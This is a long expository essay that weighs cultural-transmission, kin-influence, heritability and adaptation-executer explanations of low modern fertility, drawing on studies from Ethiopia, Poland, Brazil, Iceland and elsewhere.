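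In *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, Hanson suggests a different mechanism. He thinks people evolved to judge their rank by their wealth, which worked when average wealth hardly changed over a lifetime. Since industrialisation, nearly everyone has become rich by ancestral standards, so nearly everyone feels important. People who feel important invest in gaining still more status, through education or art for example, and put off having children in the hope of reaching a position that would let them or their descendants have many more. This is a mismatch theory, and it resembles Shenk's model of competition for status. Hanson supports it mainly with broad trends, such as longer lives and more schooling, that have other possible explanations. In 2023 he acknowledged that it also requires people to have many children once they reach the top, so modern people must be missing whatever signals let ancient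 kings know they had reached it. The British data fit his theory for women, whose fertility fell with income, but not for men, who were more likely to have children if they earned more.

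## Can culture make people have fewer children than selection would favour?

Kaplan and Hanson explain small families by how parents react to their own circumstances, such as the cost of schooling or a feeling of importance. But people also learn from others how many children to have. In Europe between 1870 and 1960, when birth rates began to fall in one region, they soon fell in neighbouring regions with the same language or culture, even less developed ones. *Social Transmission and the Spread of Modern Contraception in Rural Ethiopia* (Alvergne, Gibson and colleagues, 2011) cites this pattern as evidence that ideas about family size can spread partly independently of economic conditions.

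### Inheritance by learning

Researchers who study cultural evolution treat learning as a second system of inheritance alongside genes. In *Multilevel cultural evolution*, Wilson, Madhavan and colleagues (2023) write that natural selection needs only variation, selection and replication, whatever the mechanism. Beliefs about family size meet these conditions because they differ between people, some attract more learners than others, and learners can pass them on. How well a belief spreads depends on how many people learn it from each holder, which can be very different from how many children each holder has.

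Genes pass only from parents to children, but ideas can also spread in other ways, as Colleran (2016) explains in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*. Vertical transmission is learning from parents, oblique transmission is learning from other adults of the parents' generation, such as teachers, and horizontal transmission is learning from peers. If everybody learned only from their parents, a belief that led people to have fewer children would be learned by fewer people in the next generation, and would normally disappear. But a schoolteacher with no children can pass the same belief to hundreds of pupils.

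Learners also favour some ideas and some teachers over others. A woman may judge an idea on its merits, for example by considering whether contraception would suit her. She may also copy someone because they are successful or respected (prestige bias), or do what most people around her do (conformist bias). Copying a successful person saves her from having to work out what made them successful, but she may also pick up habits that did not contribute to their success.

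In 1985, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used prestige to explain how a norm that lowers fertility could spread. They compared biological parents with "cultural parents", the people others learn from. Nearly anyone can become a parent, but only one person can be a company's chief executive, so competition for such positions can favour people who delay having children or have fewer. The winners are more visible, and more people adopt their values. Their admirers may copy their devotion to education or work and have fewer children as a result, even if nobody tells them to have a small family.

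### A norm that halves births and doubles influence

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 adults believe in small families, and that husbands and wives agree about this. Believers have one child per couple and everyone else has two, so the next generation has 50 children of believers and 900 others. If all children adopt their parents' view, believers fall from 10 per cent of the population to 5.3 per cent (50 of 950).

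Now suppose that half the children learn their view from an adult outside the family, and that each believer attracts twice as many of these learners as a non-believer does. The 100 believers then attract as many learners as 200 non-believers would, so they teach 200 ÷ 1,100, or 18.2 per cent, of these children. Of the children who learn at home, 5.3 per cent become believers. The average of the two figures is 11.7 per cent, so the belief has spread from 10 per cent of the population even though its holders had half as many children.

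The result depends on *a*, the share of children who learn outside the family. While believers are rare, their share of the population changes each generation by a factor of

(1 − a) × 0.5 + a × 2 = 0.5 + 1.5a

This is greater than 1 when *a* is greater than one third. As believers become more common, they increasingly compete with one another for learners, so their growth slows. Their share stops changing when it reaches 3*a* − 1, or when everyone is a believer.

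| Children who learn outside the family | Growth per generation while believers are rare | Believers' final share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | × 0.8 | 0% |
| 40% | × 1.1 | 20% |
| 50% | × 1.25 | 50% |
| 60% | × 1.4 | 80% |
| 80% | × 1.7 | 100% |

In the last row, every couple ends up with one child and the population halves each generation. At every stage, a couple who ignored the norm would have left twice as many gene copies.

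A milder norm can spread with much less learning outside the family. If it reduces its holders' number of children by only 10 per cent but still doubles the number of people who learn from them, it spreads when more than about 9 per cent of children learn outside the family. Colleran reports that small differences in people's tendency to become cultural parents were also enough in a model that Richerson and Boyd published in 1984.

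### What the models assume

Later models specify who learns from whom. Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman assumed that parents pass on a taste for education, and that children in a more educated population learn more from people other than their parents, such as teachers. A preference for small families then spread faster than it could have from parents alone. Jeremy Kendal and colleagues found that such a preference could take over even against strong natural selection, as long as people learned a lot from their peers and had little tendency to conform to the existing large-family norm. In a model by Elhanan Borenstein and colleagues, contact between groups led less educated groups to adopt small families earlier than they would have in isolation, which fits the European pattern.

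Some groups limit outside influence. Old Order Anabaptists in the United States, for example, do this, and they often have high fertility although the society around them does not. In the numerical example, they would be a population with a small value of *a*.

Colleran mainly criticises these models for assuming that high-status people already have fewer children, which leaves the start of the decline unexplained. The assumption also doesn't always fit the evidence. In the developing countries that Vogl studied, imitating the rich would at first have spread large families. Among British men, the more educated were more likely to be childless but the better paid were not, so copying the educated would lower births more reliably than copying the rich.

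The models may explain the spread of low fertility better than its persistence. In a model by Martin Kolk and colleagues, people who preferred large families eventually dominated if children closely copied their parents' preferences. Low fertility persisted only if new ways of life that favoured small families kept appearing and people could adopt preferences their parents did not have.

Chance can also spread a norm, a process called cultural drift. If 100 couples in a village each teach only their own children, one couple's unusual opinion reaches about 1 per cent of the next generation, but a teacher who shapes the opinions of every child can spread hers to all of them. So a small-family norm could become common without having any advantage, because a few people who taught many others happened to hold it. Drift could equally spread a large-family norm, so on its own it can't explain why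 so many countries have moved towards smaller families.

### Advice from relatives

In 2005, Lesley Newson and colleagues proposed another cultural explanation, the kin influence hypothesis. They assumed that people encourage their relatives to have children slightly more than they encourage anyone else. Hamilton's rule gives a possible reason, since a woman's relatedness to her daughter's child is one quarter, while her relatedness to a colleague's child is about zero. Advice takes her very little effort, so selection could favour encouraging her daughter even if it only occasionally leads to another grandchild.

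In a village where people mostly talk to relatives, relatives' slight bias towards encouraging childbearing, together with natural selection, can maintain a norm of large families. When people move to towns and spend their days with classmates and colleagues, they hear less of this encouragement, and the norm weakens over generations, even if nobody admires people with small families. In *Why Do People Become Modern?*, Newson and Richerson (2009) use the same idea to explain why values keep changing in societies that industrialised several generations ago. They argue that much of this change is a gradual abandonment of norms that encouraged people to pursue genetic fitness.

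Turke's theory also predicts that couples will have fewer children if they live far from their relatives, but because they lose practical help, not encouragement. Studying couples who live far from their families but have plenty of cheap childcare could separate the theories. Turke's theory predicts that childcare would make up for much of the loss, and Newson's predicts that it wouldn't.

Alvergne and Stevens (2021), in *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, found little evidence that relatives discourage contraception. In Tanzania, women with relatives on their mother's side were more likely to use it, as were women with extended kinship ties in Thailand. In the Gambia, the presence of relatives made no difference. This counts against the hypothesis, but less than it might seem to, because the hypothesis is about the number of children, and women in high-fertility societies often use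 contraception to space births. Colleran notes that contraceptive users in sub-Saharan Africa often have more children than non-users.

### Friends in Ethiopia and neighbours in Poland

Alvergne and colleagues studied how contraception began to spread in four farming villages in southern Ethiopia. In 2008 and 2009 they collected data on 936 women, nearly all of them married. Each woman named up to five of her best female friends, the ones she talked to most, and husbands named their male friends in the same way. The women also reported when they first used modern contraception, so the researchers could check whether they were more likely to start after their friends had.

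The researchers chose best friends because many earlier studies had asked women whom they talked to about contraception. A woman who has already decided to use contraception may seek out people who know about it, so what looked like imitation in those studies could have been a search for information.

The share of women of reproductive age who had ever used modern contraception rose from less than 1 per cent before 1998 to 18.8 per cent in 2008. Friends had almost no influence on whether women started using it. Of the 176 women who had used it, 86 per cent started before any of their friends had. Taking account of friends' popularity, wealth or education, or the distance to the nearest user, did not improve predictions of who would start. The only sign of influence was that friends' behaviour seemed to matter more for women who already had many children.

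A woman's own circumstances predicted much better whether she would start using contraception. Each additional living child raised her odds of starting in a given year by 43 per cent, and having been to school roughly doubled them. Women had 3.7 children on average when they first used contraception, so most were probably spacing births or stopping once they had as many children as they wanted.

The study is good evidence that imitating friends did not start the change in these villages, but the models would not predict much imitation there. The nearest secondary school was more than 20 kilometres away and there were no jobs outside farming, so women could not gain status by having fewer children. In terms of the numerical example, people who held the norm had no more influence than anyone else.

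Other kinds of cultural influence may still have mattered. The odds of starting contraception were about a fifth as high for Orthodox Christian women as for Muslim women, which suggests that religious norms were important. *Evolutionary demography of age at last birth* suggests that schooling may have had an effect because women learned new ideas there. Hearing about contraception was not enough to make women use it. By 2008, 96 per cent of the women had heard of it, and *Social network- and community-level influences on contraceptive use* concludes that the spread of information is not the same as the spread of behaviour.

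Neighbours seem to have mattered more in rural Poland, where fertility had already been falling for decades. Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014), in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, interviewed 1,995 women in 21 villages and one town, close together and similar in religion and ethnicity. Women aged 45 or over had 3.81 children on average, compared with 2.16 for Polish women born in 1949. Community averages ranged from 3.03 to 4.75.

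Women whose education was one standard deviation above their community's average had 13 per cent fewer children. Women in communities whose average education was one standard deviation higher had 18 per cent fewer, whatever their own education. Colleran and colleagues emphasise that the second effect is larger, but it may not be, because the plausible ranges (8 to 19 per cent and 10 to 26 per cent) overlap so much. It is more certain that the neighbours' education mattered at all, after allowing for wealth, farming, population density and involvement in the market economy. The researchers predicted 3.25 children for women in the least educated community and 1.64 in the most educated, independently of the women's own characteristics.

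Less educated women accounted for the differences in family size between communities, having fewer children where more of their neighbours had been to university or college. Colleran and colleagues expected that if parents were simply competing to give their children a better education, the community's education would matter most for highly educated women, but they found no sign of this.

Two other predictions failed. Women in more educated communities did not have a larger share of non-relatives, or of people their own age, among their close contacts. This is further evidence against the kin influence hypothesis, at least in these villages. However, the women's close contacts were 12 per cent more educated for each standard deviation increase in community education, and nearly half of these contacts lived outside the community.

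The researchers interviewed each woman only once, so they could not see whether anyone changed her mind after meeting educated neighbours. Women who wanted small families may have moved to more educated places, or those places may have differed in ways the survey did not measure, such as school quality. Even so, the results are hard to explain if women respond only to their own income and education.

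### Soap operas in Brazil

In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), the economists La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea studied the families portrayed in Brazilian soap operas, or *novelas*. Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although the government had no population control policy. Meanwhile, most Brazilians watched the Globo network's evening *novelas*. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under in 115 *novelas* from 1965 to 1999, 72 per cent had no children and 21 per cent had only one.

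Globo's signal reached different parts of the country in different years, so the researchers could compare births in places that had it with births in places that did not yet. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes their main finding that Globo lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by half a percentage point, or 5 per cent of the average, about the same as the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling. If that effect lasted from age 15 to 49, it would add up to about 0.18 fewer children per woman. The researchers estimate that the signal accounts for about 7 per cent of the decline in fertility.

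The working paper by La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), also titled *Soap Operas and Fertility*, reports evidence that Globo did not simply arrive first in places where births were already falling. Births did not start to fall before Globo arrived, and its presence in a neighbouring area did not predict lower fertility. Governments had also handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, so the network is less likely to have expanded according to birth rates.

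It is harder to show that the *novelas*, rather than television in general, made the difference. A rival network that relied on shows from Mexico and the United States had no significant effect on births, but this does not prove its effect was smaller than Globo's. Births fell more after *novelas* about people moving up in society, and among women close in age to the heroines. Parents also seem to have paid attention to the characters' names. In areas with Globo, the 20 most popular baby names included a current main character's name 33 per cent of the time, against 8.5 per cent elsewhere.

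These results come closest to showing that a norm can spread without passing from parents to children. Millions of people can admire a childless fictional heroine, and this doesn't reduce anyone's number of descendants until viewers copy her.

The three studies together support a limited version of the cultural explanation. Alvergne and Stevens write that there is still no direct causal evidence that people adopt small families by copying prestigious people, and the Polish women may instead have been following the most common behaviour around them. But the Polish and Brazilian results are hard to explain with Hanson's theory that growing wealth leads people to put off having children. Neighbours' education mattered in Poland even after the researchers controlled for wealth, and Globo had its strongest effect on poorer and less educated Brazilians. Hanson may still be right about why some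 richer people began to have small families, which the cultural models don't explain.

### The cost of a useful ability

Defenders of the view that humans are well adapted can accept all of this evidence. Social learning evolved because it raised genetic fitness, and picking up an occasional bad norm may be a side effect. Wilson and colleagues write that cultural learning allowed our ancestors to adapt to new environments much faster than genetic change could, and so spread across the globe. Genetic change sometimes followed cultural change. For example, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread after people began to keep dairy animals.

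Selection can favour learning from successful people even if it exposes learners to a norm that reduces their number of surviving children. Suppose that learners acquire better tools and skills, which increase that number by 30 per cent, while the norm reduces it by 20 per cent. Learners still have more surviving children than people who don't learn from others, since 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. If the norm instead halves the number, learners have only 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 times as many, and selection would favour people who were more careful about whom they copied.

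The benefits also have to go to the people who lose fitness by having fewer children. In a modern country, people benefit from vaccines and clean water whether or not they adopt the small-family norm. Colleran notes that the Old Order Anabaptists accept some outside innovations while keeping norms that block changes in family size. Couples who copy their neighbours' small families lose fitness relative to the Anabaptists and get no additional children in return. Social learning was useful in the past, which explains why people have the ability, but that doesn't show that copying small families raises fitness now.

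Colleran suggests that low fertility might still benefit whole groups. A country with fewer children has a larger share of working-age people for a time, which can make it richer, and richer countries attract migrants and imitators. This may help explain why the norm of having few children spreads, even when the country's own people leave fewer descendants. But attracting migrants and imitators doesn't count towards anyone's inclusive fitness.

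Under the species standard, social learning has been a great success so far. Farming and medicine both depend on it, and even a widespread small-family norm would take centuries to cancel the population growth they made possible. Under the attainable standard, a couple who have food and time for a third child but stop at two fall short, whether they stop for their own reasons or because their friends did.

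The defence doesn't help people meet the motivation standard either. Someone who copies an admired neighbour wants to be like the neighbour, and that desire is a proxy for fitness like any other. It used to raise fitness because admired people were usually good at surviving and raising children in local conditions.

The evidence fits the robustness standard worst. The Polish results suggest that the same woman would have about twice as many children in one village as in another nearby, mainly because her neighbours would be different. If people came to admire the parents of large families, the same social influence could raise birth rates again.

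## Is natural selection already acting against low fertility?

Some readers of Cannell's essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* replied that low fertility will correct itself. One argued that populations with fewer than 2.1 children per woman will die out and groups that have more children, such as the Amish, will replace them. On this view, people might eventually come to love having children more than they enjoy sex. This requires children to inherit their parents' tendency to have many or few children, and how strongly they inherit it determines how fast fertility could recover.

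### Heritability and the breeder's equation

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that comes from genetic differences between its members. If family size has a heritability of 0.3, genes account for 30 per cent of the differences in family size between people in that population, not for 30 per cent of any one person's children.

The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher made an early estimate of the heritability of fertility in 1930. He found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each additional child her mother had had, and 0.11 more for each additional child her grandmother had had. A mother passes on half her genes, so if only genes mattered, the heritability would be twice the figure for mothers, or about 0.4. The figure for grandmothers fits too, because a grandmother passes on a quarter of her genes. But a family custom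 that half of daughters kept up would produce the same pattern.

Twin studies are better at separating the effects of genes from those of family customs. If identical twins have more similar numbers of children than fraternal twins do, the extra similarity is probably genetic. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reports that heritability estimates for modern populations mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.4.

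These figures are surprisingly high, because selection tends to remove alleles that lower the number of offspring and so should have left little genetic variation in family size. Heritability seems to have risen with the demographic transition. Among female Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910, it was close to zero before the transition and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during it. Kim (2019) suggests this happened because looser expectations about family life let psychological differences affect how many children people have. When most women married and few could control births, a woman who didn't much want children probably had about as many as one who wanted them very much.

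Animal breeders predict the effect of selection on a trait with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

R, the response, is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next, and h² is heritability. S, the selection differential, is the average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average of everyone in their generation.

Suppose that out of ten women, three have no children, one has one, three have two and three have three. They have 16 children, a mean of 1.6 per woman. No child has a childless mother, and nine of the 16 come from families of three, so the average child's mother has (1 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 9 × 3) ÷ 16 = 2.5 children. The selection differential is the difference between these averages, 2.5 − 1.6 = 0.9. When the trait is number of children, the selection differential always equals the variance divided by the mean, here 1.44 ÷ 1.6.

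With a heritability of 0.1, the average number of children rises by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in one generation, from 1.6 to 1.69. Reaching 2.1 takes about six generations, or 180 years if a generation lasts 30 years. By then the population would have shrunk to about 42 per cent of its original size. With a heritability of 0.3, reaching 2.1 takes two generations.

This calculation assumes that the heritability and the differential stay the same. If the variance stays at 1.44 while the mean rises, the differential shrinks and the recovery takes seven generations. The calculation also assumes that selection acts equally on men and women, and that children from large families are as likely as others to become parents. The Swedish registers support this last assumption, and *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf, Stulp and colleagues, 2015) cites evidence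 that the genes that influence how many children people have also influence how many grandchildren they have. Finally, the calculation assumes that nothing else, such as new customs, housing costs or contraceptives, changes average fertility. This is the least plausible assumption, since in Denmark even the heritability changed greatly within a few decades.

### Which alleles are spreading?

Geneticists use polygenic scores to investigate which genetic variants are becoming more common, which twin studies can't show. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many variants to predict a trait such as height or years of schooling. If people with high scores have fewer children than average, the variants that raise the score are becoming rarer.

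Beauchamp (2016), in *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, calculated genetic scores for seven traits in Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. The clearest result was selection for less education, by about a month and a half of schooling per generation. Actual schooling rose by far more over the same period, and Beauchamp warned against projecting the result beyond one generation.

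In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) studied a larger sample, 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. Women whose education score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average and had their first child 0.59 years later. Men with the same difference in score had 0.054 fewer children.

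The Price equation turns these figures into a rate of change. The score has a variance of 1, so its effect on number of children equals the covariance between the two. Dividing −0.084 by the women's average of 2.84 children, then halving the result because a mother supplies only half of a child's genes, gives a change of −0.015 standard deviations per generation. The same calculation for men gives −0.010. Together these come to about −0.009 per decade. People with high scores also have children later, which slows the spread of their alleles. Allowing for this changes the figure to −0.010. Kong and colleagues found a similar decline of 0.012 per decade when they compared the scores of people born in different years from 1940 onwards.

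The decline came mainly from early births. When the researchers left out children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, women's scores were no longer related to how many children they had. Women with high scores had fewer children in their twenties but made up for it after 30. Selection in Iceland therefore seems to have favoured becoming a mother early, which is different from wanting a large family.

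Other researchers look directly for variants associated with number of children. Mathieson and colleagues (2023), in *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection*, studied 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 places in the genome where variants were associated with number of children or with childlessness. Many of these places affect the timing of puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis or the age at menopause. One of the 43 is *FADS*, a group of genes that help the body process fats and that selection also acted on in the distant past. Variants in another gene, *ARHGAP27*, were associated with more children but a shorter reproductive lifespan.

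*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (2022) compared 33 polygenic scores with number of children in 409,629 people in Britain. Average scores for several traits rose or fell by around 5 per cent of a standard deviation across 30 years of births. Selection could have caused these changes, but so could emigration or differences in who volunteered for the study.

Mills and Mathieson (2022), in *The challenge of detecting recent natural selection in human populations*, note that most earlier methods could detect selection only over thousands of years, and that selection over decades remains hard to interpret. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* (2023) notes the lack of information about African and Asian populations and describes the evidence on education and income as conflicting. Still, the studies leave little doubt that some alleles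 are becoming more common in modern populations. They don't show that alleles for wanting more children are spreading fast enough to raise birth rates.

### Will birth rates recover?

The UN's forecasters assume that fertility in a country past the demographic transition will move around a long-run average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with the breeder's equation and a heritability of 0.3. They assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so the selection differential is always 1. Their model therefore adds 0.3 children per woman each generation, or 0.05 every five years.

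Their model projects 2.46 children per woman in Europe by the end of the century, compared with 1.83 in the UN's model, and 2.67 in North America, compared with 1.85. The world figures are 2.21 and 1.82, so the population would still be growing under their model. The model assumes that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which probably makes fertility recover too fast, because two-child families are much more common in rich countries than that distribution predicts. Less variation in family size means a smaller selection differential.

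The result also depends on how fertility would change without selection. Hanson explains in *How Long Will Population Fall?* that Collins and Page assume that, apart from the effect of heritability, fertility soon stops declining. A decline of 0.1 children per decade would cancel the entire effect they predict. World fertility has already fallen to about 2.2, much sooner than their model predicted.

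In Kolk and colleagues' 2014 model, people who prefer large families eventually dominate unless new ways of life keep appearing. The model also explains why fertility falls first. As Collins and Page describe it, many people in a high-fertility population would prefer a small family but have no one to learn that way of life from. Once a few people adopt it, it spreads quickly and births fall.

Arenberg and colleagues (2022) reply that inheritance is not enough to guarantee a recovery. They argue first that fertility is also falling in groups that have more children than average, and may end up below replacement there too. They also argue that children resemble their parents only imperfectly. *Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*, an earlier version of the paper, makes this second argument too.

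Suppose that couples in one group have three children each, but only 60 per cent of those children go on to have large families. All other couples have 1.4 children each, none of whom have large families. Each couple in the first group then produces 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 children who go on to have large families, so the group shrinks by a tenth every generation, even though its members have more than twice as many children as everyone else. Its share of the population settles at a quarter, because some of its children join the other group every generation. The whole population then shrinks by a tenth every generation, and selection never brings fertility back to replacement level.

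### The Amish and other large families

To maintain its size, a group must keep two thirds of its children if couples have three each, but only one third if they have six. The usual estimate is that at least 85 per cent of Amish children join the church as adults, well above either threshold. If 400,000 people had six children per couple and kept 85 per cent of them, each generation would be 2.55 times as large as the last, and after 11 generations they would outnumber today's world population.

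Dean Spears, one of Arenberg's co-authors, says in the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *How much does global population decline matter?* (2025) that this is mathematically possible but unlikely. Children would have to stay in the group and keep having large families, generation after generation. He gives the French Catholics of Quebec as a counterexample, since they had some of the highest birth rates anywhere in the twentieth century. Michael Geruso, who wrote *After the Spike* with him, comes from such a family. Geruso's grandmother's generation had perhaps nine siblings, but he has one brother and one child. In India, Spears says, birth rates are falling among Hindus and Muslims, in towns and in the countryside, and in much smaller subgroups. He also says that lifetime fertility has fallen below 1.9 children in 26 countries and has not returned to two in any of them.

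This is good evidence that most high-fertility groups won't come to dominate the world's population, but a single lasting exception eventually would, and Spears accepts that he can't rule one out. The Amish are the most likely candidate because they have kept large families in a rich, low-fertility country. One participant in the discussion of Cannell's essay doubted that any group could be immune to outside influence without being so rigid that the rest of society would consider it abusive, especially towards children.

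If the Amish kept growing, their alleles would spread, but not necessarily because those alleles make people want children. Customs could cause the growth, and then any allele more common among the Amish than elsewhere would spread, including alleles for eye colour. Within the group, selection might favour a temperament that makes people content to stay.

### Genes change more slowly than customs

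Genetic change has small effects compared with changing circumstances. Kong and colleagues estimated that the genetic decline they found could lower average IQ by at most about 0.3 points per decade, if it affects all the relevant genes in the same way. Measured IQ rose by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978, probably because people's surroundings changed. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) makes a similar comparison for the timing of births. Selection strongly favours women who have children early, yet women in Europe and the United States had their first child much later at the end of the twentieth century than in the middle.

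Births per woman in Bangladesh have fallen by an average of about 3 per generation since 1970. That is ten times as fast as selection raises fertility in Collins and Page's model, and more than 30 times as fast as it does in the example with a heritability of 0.1.

Customs don't always lower fertility, however, while selection keeps favoring larger families as long as children inherit the tendency to have them. Collins and Page accept that new technologies or ways of life could delay a recovery, but argue that each new influence would have to differ from those that the growing part of the population has already withstood. People in rich countries already control almost completely how many children they have, and few children die, so further progress in birth control or child survival can't reduce births much more. This is a reasonable argument about the very long run, but it gives no reason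 to expect a recovery this century.

### What a recovery would show about people today

If birth rates recover through selection, people alive today will not have become any better at spreading their genes. In the example of the ten women, none of them changes the number of children she chose to have. The average rises because the three childless women have no daughters, while the three mothers of three have nine children between them.

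A genetic recovery in fertility would count against the claim that people today do what selection favours. Selection can raise average fertility only if people with larger families leave more descendants, which means the typical person has fewer children than would maximise fitness. Typical behaviour doesn't meet biologists' weaker definition of maximising either, because the common type is not stable in a population that is returning to large families. Another commenter made a similar point in reply to the claim that high-fertility groups will inherit the world. If the people most able to choose their family size choose small families, they are departing from what selection favours as soon as they can.

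The descendants who brought birth rates back up might not want fitness either. They could have larger families because they reach puberty earlier, become parents younger or find babies more appealing. They would come closer to the attainable standard than people today do, but would still fail the motivation standard. Whether they met the robustness standard would depend on how they behaved when technology next changed their options.

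## Do people pursue fitness, or only things that used to produce it?

People who have large families because they reach puberty early, or because they love babies, raise their fitness without thinking about it. Evolutionary psychologists argue that reproduction has always worked this way. In their view, selection favoured particular mechanisms because they raised fitness in past conditions, and these mechanisms keep working the same way when conditions change, whether or not they still raise fitness.

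### Executing adaptations

In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), Tooby and Cosmides conclude that humans are "adaptation-executers, not fitness-strivers". They were answering the anthropologist Paul Turke, who had defended testing whether people's behaviour raises their fitness today. Tooby and Cosmides think this is the wrong place to look for explanations. An adaptation is a feature that spread because it solved a recurring problem better than the alternatives did, so only its effects in past generations can explain why people have it.

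Their main argument is that no organism can choose what to do by its effect on fitness, because the information it would need isn't available when it has to act. If a six-month-old baby's body spends 14 per cent of its energy on its immune system instead of 12, that could affect whether the person has a child at 42, but nothing in the baby could detect this. Fitness is also relative, so the baby would need to know how every alternative would have turned out. Learning from experience works only for results that show up soon enough, and a learner still needs a rule about which results are good, which also comes from selection. The comparison between alternatives happens across generations, as individuals with better rules leave more descendants.

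Organisms respond to cues that used to accompany fitness. In Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated children grew up together in small groups, people from the same group generally felt no sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to a mechanism that dampens sexual interest in anyone a person lived with closely in early childhood. Among our ancestors those people were usually brothers and sisters, so the mechanism prevented incest. In a kibbutz it put people off suitable partners. A researcher who assumed that behaviour must raise fitness now would have to look for a hidden advantage in avoiding those partners.

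Flexible behaviour is compatible with this view. In one species of cleaner fish, individuals typically start life female and turn male if they become the largest fish in their group. Adjusting its sex to its circumstances raises a fish's fitness, but the fish only has to follow a simple rule about size. Parents who have fewer children when schooling is expensive may also be following a rule that used to raise fitness, as Kaplan proposed.

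Past conditions don't fully determine which rule a species ends up with. In *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, Hanson gives the example that our ancestors could have evolved to recognise water by its smell or by its feel, and both would have worked equally well as long as that smell and feel always went together. Only a new liquid that smelled like water but felt different would reveal which method people used.

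In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) defended the same position and added that counting children is a poor way to identify adaptations. Even if fever helps the body fight infection, people with the highest fevers might have fewer children than people with no fever, because those without fever were never ill. He writes that the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone now.

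Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* argues that organisms carry out their adaptations rather than pursue fitness itself. Fifty thousand years ago, human taste buds directed people to sugar and fat, which were scarce. Today they direct people to ice cream, and bread doesn't taste worse for lacking the nutrients that leaves and nuts used to supply. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds tried to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, which doesn't happen. Yudkowsky compares taste buds to a Phillips screwdriver, which won't change shape to fit a flat-head screw even though its designer meant it for turning screws.

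One reader objected that the essay confuses how organisms behave with why. The chess computer Deep Blue executes instructions, but executing them is how it finds good positions. Organisms might likewise maximise their expected fitness by executing adaptations, and have wrong expectations in unfamiliar surroundings. The comparison is weak because Deep Blue's program scores each position and searches for moves that improve the score, while human psychology doesn't seem to include a score of descendants. The objection also makes the claim that organisms maximise fitness compatible with any behaviour, since even a man who decides against children would count as maximising his fitness on mistaken expectations.

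Tooby and Cosmides's argument is about motives, and it applies to gulls and oak trees as much as to people. Little follows from it about how many descendants anyone will have, since an organism that executes adaptations will do well wherever the present resembles the past. Tooby and Cosmides write that, for their purposes, no large issue depends on whether modern behaviour is adaptive overall. To find out whether a proxy now reduces the number of descendants people have, researchers have to study that particular proxy.

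### Supernormal stimuli

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed in the mid-twentieth century that animals can prefer an imitation to the real thing. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red spot on their parent's yellow bill. When Tinbergen offered chicks various models, a thin red rod with white bands near the tip drew more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers, given a choice, tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli because they produce a stronger response than the natural object. Chicks only needed a rule that distinguished a bill from the other things around a nest. Chicks had never encountered banded red rods, so there had been no selection against pecking at them.

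A few wasted pecks barely affect a chick's fitness. A supernormal stimulus lowers fitness only if the response takes the place of something that would have led to more descendants. Male jewel beetles in Western Australia lose time they could spend mating with females when they try to mate with discarded brown beer bottles, which resemble an enormous female in colour and texture.

Sweet and processed food is the most popular example of something people pursue at the expense of their fitness, but there is little evidence that it lowers fitness. Yudkowsky describes a chain from eating chocolate to getting fat, to getting fewer dates, to having fewer children, but he offers no data for any of the links. Much of the harm from overeating, such as heart disease, comes after most people have finished having children, and the countries with the most ice cream also raise nearly all their children to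 adulthood. One cookie has no noticeable effect on anybody's descendants, so Yudkowsky overstates his case when he writes that nobody deliberately maximising their fitness would eat one unless they were starving. Food does show that a desire can persist after its object has stopped being useful. Symons thinks fast food may reveal more about human appetite than the diet of hunter-gatherers does.

Symons has better evidence of losses from tobacco and cannabis among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. He cites a 1985 report by Bailey that about half the men and a third of the women smoked. Some spent 11 hours in a day walking to a village, working there for two hours and walking back, to get enough to smoke for 12 hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn large amounts of food and goods. Men who smoked tended to be poorer, and poorer men tended to have less success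 in obtaining wives. These two correlations don't prove that smokers had fewer wives, and poverty may have led some men to smoke. But smokers did lose time and food, and no one has shown similar losses from cookies.

Tooby and Cosmides mention people who buy erotica instead of looking for a mate, alongside people who steal to buy opiates and poor people in India who sell their blood to buy cinema tickets. Pornography provides sexual cues that used to indicate a possible mate, without providing one. Whether it reduces the number of children depends on what its users would otherwise have done. A man who watches it because he has no partner may have just as many children as he would have without it, while a man who stops looking for a partner because of it may have none. Comparing the family sizes of users and non-users can't distinguish these two cases. A better test would copy the study of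 Brazilian soap operas and compare births in places that got fast internet early with births in places that got it late.

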